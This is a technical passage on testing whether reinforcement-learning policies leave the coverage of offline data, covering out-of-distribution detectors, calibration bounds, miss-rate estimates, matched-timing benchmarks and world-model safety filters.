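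Testing many policies causes a similar problem, which worsens if someone optimises a policy against the detector. Suppose the detector misses 2 per cent of uncovered policies. If a search tries 100 independent uncovered policies, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one passes, and a search that keeps only passing policies may well return it. The 2 per cent rate applies only to policies chosen without reference to the detector. An optimiser that can read the score may find these errors much faster than random trials would.

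*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha et al., 2025) describes a deployment test that reuses its data in this way. Several value networks score a fixed dataset from the target environment. If their variance exceeds a threshold, the method widens the range of simulated conditions, retrains the policy and the networks, and scores the same dataset again. It repeats this until the variance no longer exceeds the threshold. Retraining could lower the variance by making the networks' outputs more similar on those records, even if the policy is still unsuited to the target environment. A second set of target records, held out until the end, would be a cleaner test.

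A union bound can help if the number of possible queries is limited in advance. If a test errs with probability at most $\beta$ on each fixed policy, it errs on at least one of $M$ policies with probability at most $M\beta$. A deterministic search that receives only pass-or-fail answers can reach at most $2^{k}$ different policies after $k$ answers. Ten answers allow up to 1,024 policies, so keeping the overall error probability below 5 per cent requires a $\beta$ of about 0.005 per cent. Bounds that hold for all policies at once, such as the one for REP-LCB, do not need this correction.

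The alternative is to recalibrate on fresh data. Held-out runs that the search never used make the false-alarm rate valid again, but not the missed-detection rate, because they contain only covered behaviour. For that, the verifier needs new uncovered queries from the same kind of search.

Some methods reweight the old calibration data instead. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) does this to account for a policy chosen using those data, without splitting them further. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends weighted calibration to several rounds in which an agent's choices change the data. In its experiments, the intervals stayed informative when the agent's ability to shift the data was limited.

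### Measuring missed detections

To measure missed detections, the verifier needs queries that it knows are uncovered. If the log combines several behaviour policies, the verifier can remove every record from one of them, train the model and detector on the rest, and query the removed policy. The verifier must also retrain the feature map, since a map trained on the withheld records may separate them unusually well. Removing a whole region of states and actions is often a clearer test, because the removed policy may visit much the same states as the others. The next states in the withheld records show whether the model's predictions were wrong in the cases the detector missed.

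A simulator gives more control. Liu, Zhao and colleagues built a protocol in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) for comparing methods that choose among value estimates or models. They know the true environment, so they can compute each method's real error. In one experiment with the Hopper robot, they mixed data from the target policy with data from a policy designed to give very little coverage of it, and varied the proportions. Most methods became less accurate as the target policy's share fell.

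The same design would suit a coverage detector, whose estimate of missing mass should rise as the share falls. However, any positive share $\lambda$ keeps the density ratio below $1/\lambda$. A share of 1 per cent therefore gives thin coverage, with about 32 target-policy records in a dataset of the same size (3,200), and only a share of zero can create a true gap.

The test queries should include moderate departures from the data. Liu and colleagues found that choosing among three simulators led to the largest errors when the simulators differed by an intermediate amount. Very similar simulators gave nearly the same answer, and very different ones were easy to tell apart. The same is probably true of coverage tests, since a detector that flags very different behaviour may still miss a policy that departs from the log only in a few situations.

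If the detector misses none of 60 independent uncovered queries, the 95 per cent upper limit on its miss rate $p$ solves

$$(1-p)^{60}=0.05,\qquad p\approx 4.9\%.$$

A single miss raises the upper limit on the miss rate to 7.7 per cent, and a limit of 1 per cent requires 299 trials without a miss. Runs from the same withheld policy are not independent trials, because the policy tends to behave similarly in each. If 60 runs come from only ten policies, it is safer to count them as ten trials, which gives a limit of 26 per cent even with no misses.

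The limit applies only to queries drawn in the same way as the trials. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) show how much this matters in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They calibrated a safety filter on hazardous actions instead of safe ones, so that the ranking argument limits missed hazards. In their simulated task, a planner pushes a ball through a maze with a block in a random position. They took one hazard from each of 598 held-out episodes and set the cut-off to accept at most 2 per cent of hazards.

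On new data, a filter that used the world model's latent states accepted 1.8 per cent of hazards overall, as intended, but 15.3 per cent of those that the block caused. The encoder had discarded the block's position, so the filter could not distinguish a safe push from one that hit the block. The overall rate did not show this failure because most hazards involved only the walls.

Limiting missed hazards also increases false alarms. The same filter rejected 30 per cent of safe actions, and the planner reached 39 per cent of its goals with the filter and 72 per cent without it. A filter with a separate encoder, trained on safety labels, rejected 16 per cent of safe actions and accepted 2.9 per cent of block hazards. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and have not yet extended the guarantee to actions that a planner proposes.

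A verifier could calibrate a coverage test the same way, using withheld queries that the data doesn't cover in place of hazards. It should then report the miss rate separately for each kind of gap.

### When drift looks like detection

Published comparisons of detectors are useful for designing a test, but they mostly cover faults that begin during an episode, such as sensor noise or altered dynamics, rather than gaps in the offline data. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) found that DEEDEE, a very simple detector, can compete with much more complex ones. It takes the last ten values of each state variable and computes their mean and a measure of how close the latest value is to the others. Of the detectors it was compared with, the earlier DEXTER computes 794 features for each variable, and PEDM uses an ensemble of dynamics models to predict the next state and scores the prediction error.

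DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than DEXTER in 16 of 24 tests with time-correlated noise, and a higher AUROC than PEDM in 23 of them. It trained in about two seconds, while PEDM took four minutes and DEXTER took twenty minutes. But PEDM was far better at detecting most of the severe faults in Reacher, a simulated robot arm.

| Severe fault in Reacher | DEEDEE | PEDM |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled actions | 0.65 | 0.95 |
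| Noisy actions | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Offset actions | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Changed body mass | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| External force | 0.65 | 0.98 |

This may be because correlated noise changes the level or shape of a signal, which simple statistics capture, while a change in the effects of actions shows up more clearly as prediction error.

These AUROC figures compare steps before and after the fault within the same episode. Mittag and colleagues found that a detector can score well on this comparison without detecting the fault, because a model's prediction errors often rise late in an episode even when nothing is wrong. When they marked a fictitious fault in clean episodes, eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to detect it, including PEDM but not DEXTER. Their study did not include DEEDEE, so it is unclear how much drift over the episode contributed to its results.

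The remedy is to run a clean twin of every faulty episode with the same random seed and compare the two episodes' scores at the same step. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) introduced this protocol in a benchmark on a simulated lunar lander. Under matched timing, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54, close to chance. Delayed observations remained hard to detect, probably because an observation from a few steps earlier looks normal on its own.

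Matched timing can also change conclusions about how to design a detector. In a pilot with one policy and no matching, giving the detector access to actions seemed to improve AUROC by 0.09. With matched timing and ten policies per task, the improvement was 0.01.

Imagined rollouts need the same precaution, so a verifier should compare a queried rollout's score at step 40, for example, with held-out rollouts' scores at the same step. Mittag and colleagues calibrated their detector separately for each time step, which shortened its average detection delay by 16 steps. They also used separate episodes for fitting the detector, estimating the normal score at each step, setting the threshold and testing.

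### Checks that need deployment observations

Once the policy is running, a verifier with access to deployment states or transitions can add further checks. The filter of Seo and colleagues uses the robot's current camera images to predict the outcome of the next proposed action. If ensemble disagreement exceeds the calibrated threshold, the filter treats the predicted outcome as a failure. It also learns which actions lead towards such outcomes, so it can switch to a fallback policy before the robot reaches one.

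They tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three.

| Filter | Safe successes | Failures | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and high uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The uncertainty check reduced failures by a third compared with the simpler filter, but one run in five still failed. Seo and colleagues say that their calibration covers only the uncertainty threshold, not the safety of the whole system.

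The method in *When World Models Lie* measures the model's prediction error directly. Its observed residual is the distance between the predicted latent state and the one that the encoder infers from the new camera image. From recent residuals, the method sets a radius around the next prediction and judges safety by the worst latent state it can find within that radius. It adjusts the radius through a parameter $\alpha_t$:

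$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest residual exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target share of such steps, and $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment. A lower $\alpha_t$ gives a larger radius.

This rule does not require exchangeability. After $T$ steps, the share of residuals outside the radius differs from $\alpha$ by at most $(\max\{\alpha,1-\alpha\}+\lambda)/(\lambda T)$. With the values used in the experiments, $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$, the bound is 0.17 after 100 steps and 0.017 after 1,000.

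In practice, the method also caps the radius to avoid implausible latent states. It sets the cap from held-out trajectories, so the guarantee again depends on exchangeability. For the real robot, the combined guarantee is that, with probability at least 75 per cent, the share of residuals outside the radius is at most 45 per cent plus the adjustment term. This guarantee is weak and concerns prediction error rather than safety. It may also fail once the filter intervenes, because the calibration runs may not include the filter's recovery actions.

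The experiments are more encouraging than the guarantee. In one, a simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Ensemble disagreement stayed below its threshold until the car crashed, but the residual rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and the new filter steered the car away from the obstacle. In another experiment, a real robot arm was tested 480 times on throwing a tomato into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, the new filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best competing filter.

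Residuals provide evidence only after a step has been taken. In Mittag and colleagues' comparison, the fastest detectors took 11 to 13 steps on average to raise an alarm after a fault began. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and running ten checks per second covers 22 metres in 11 steps. If the first uncovered action causes irreversible harm, the residual comes too late to prevent it. Monitoring can therefore limit the damage from a wrong verdict, but it cannot replace a test before deployment.

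### What the verdict should contain

A verdict of "in distribution" is too vague to support a safety claim. The table shows a more detailed verdict for a hypothetical policy, ignoring sampling error in the simulation.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Query | One fixed version of the policy, with the same starting conditions as the log |
| Horizon | 100 steps |
| Assumed structure | Simulated runs match real ones until they first leave the data |
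| Threshold | The 951st smallest of 1,000 held-out run scores |
| Simulation result | 2% of runs fail without a flag, and 6% are flagged |
| Measured error rates | False alarms: at most 5% for runs like those in the log. Missed detections: none in 60 runs from 60 withheld policies, so at most 4.9% with 95% confidence |
| Estimated missing mass | Between 0 and 6.3% |

The detector flagged 6 per cent of the policy's runs and should catch at least 95.1 per cent of those that leave the data, so the missing mass is at most 6.3 per cent. It could also be zero, because every flag could be a false alarm if the policy's runs differ from the log.

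The verifier adds the 2 per cent of runs that failed without a flag, the 6 per cent that were flagged, and up to 0.3 per cent that left the data unnoticed, which gives a highest possible failure rate of 8.3 per cent. The lowest possible rate is 1.7 per cent, which is 2 per cent minus 0.3, since some of the simulated failures may have followed an unnoticed exit.

Under these assumptions, the evidence supports the claim that the policy fails in at most 10 per cent of runs and contradicts the claim that it fails in at most 1 per cent. The claim that it fails in at most 5 per cent is undetermined, and the procedure must allow that verdict. If the policy came from a search against this detector, the measured miss rate no longer applies, and the 10 per cent claim becomes undetermined too.
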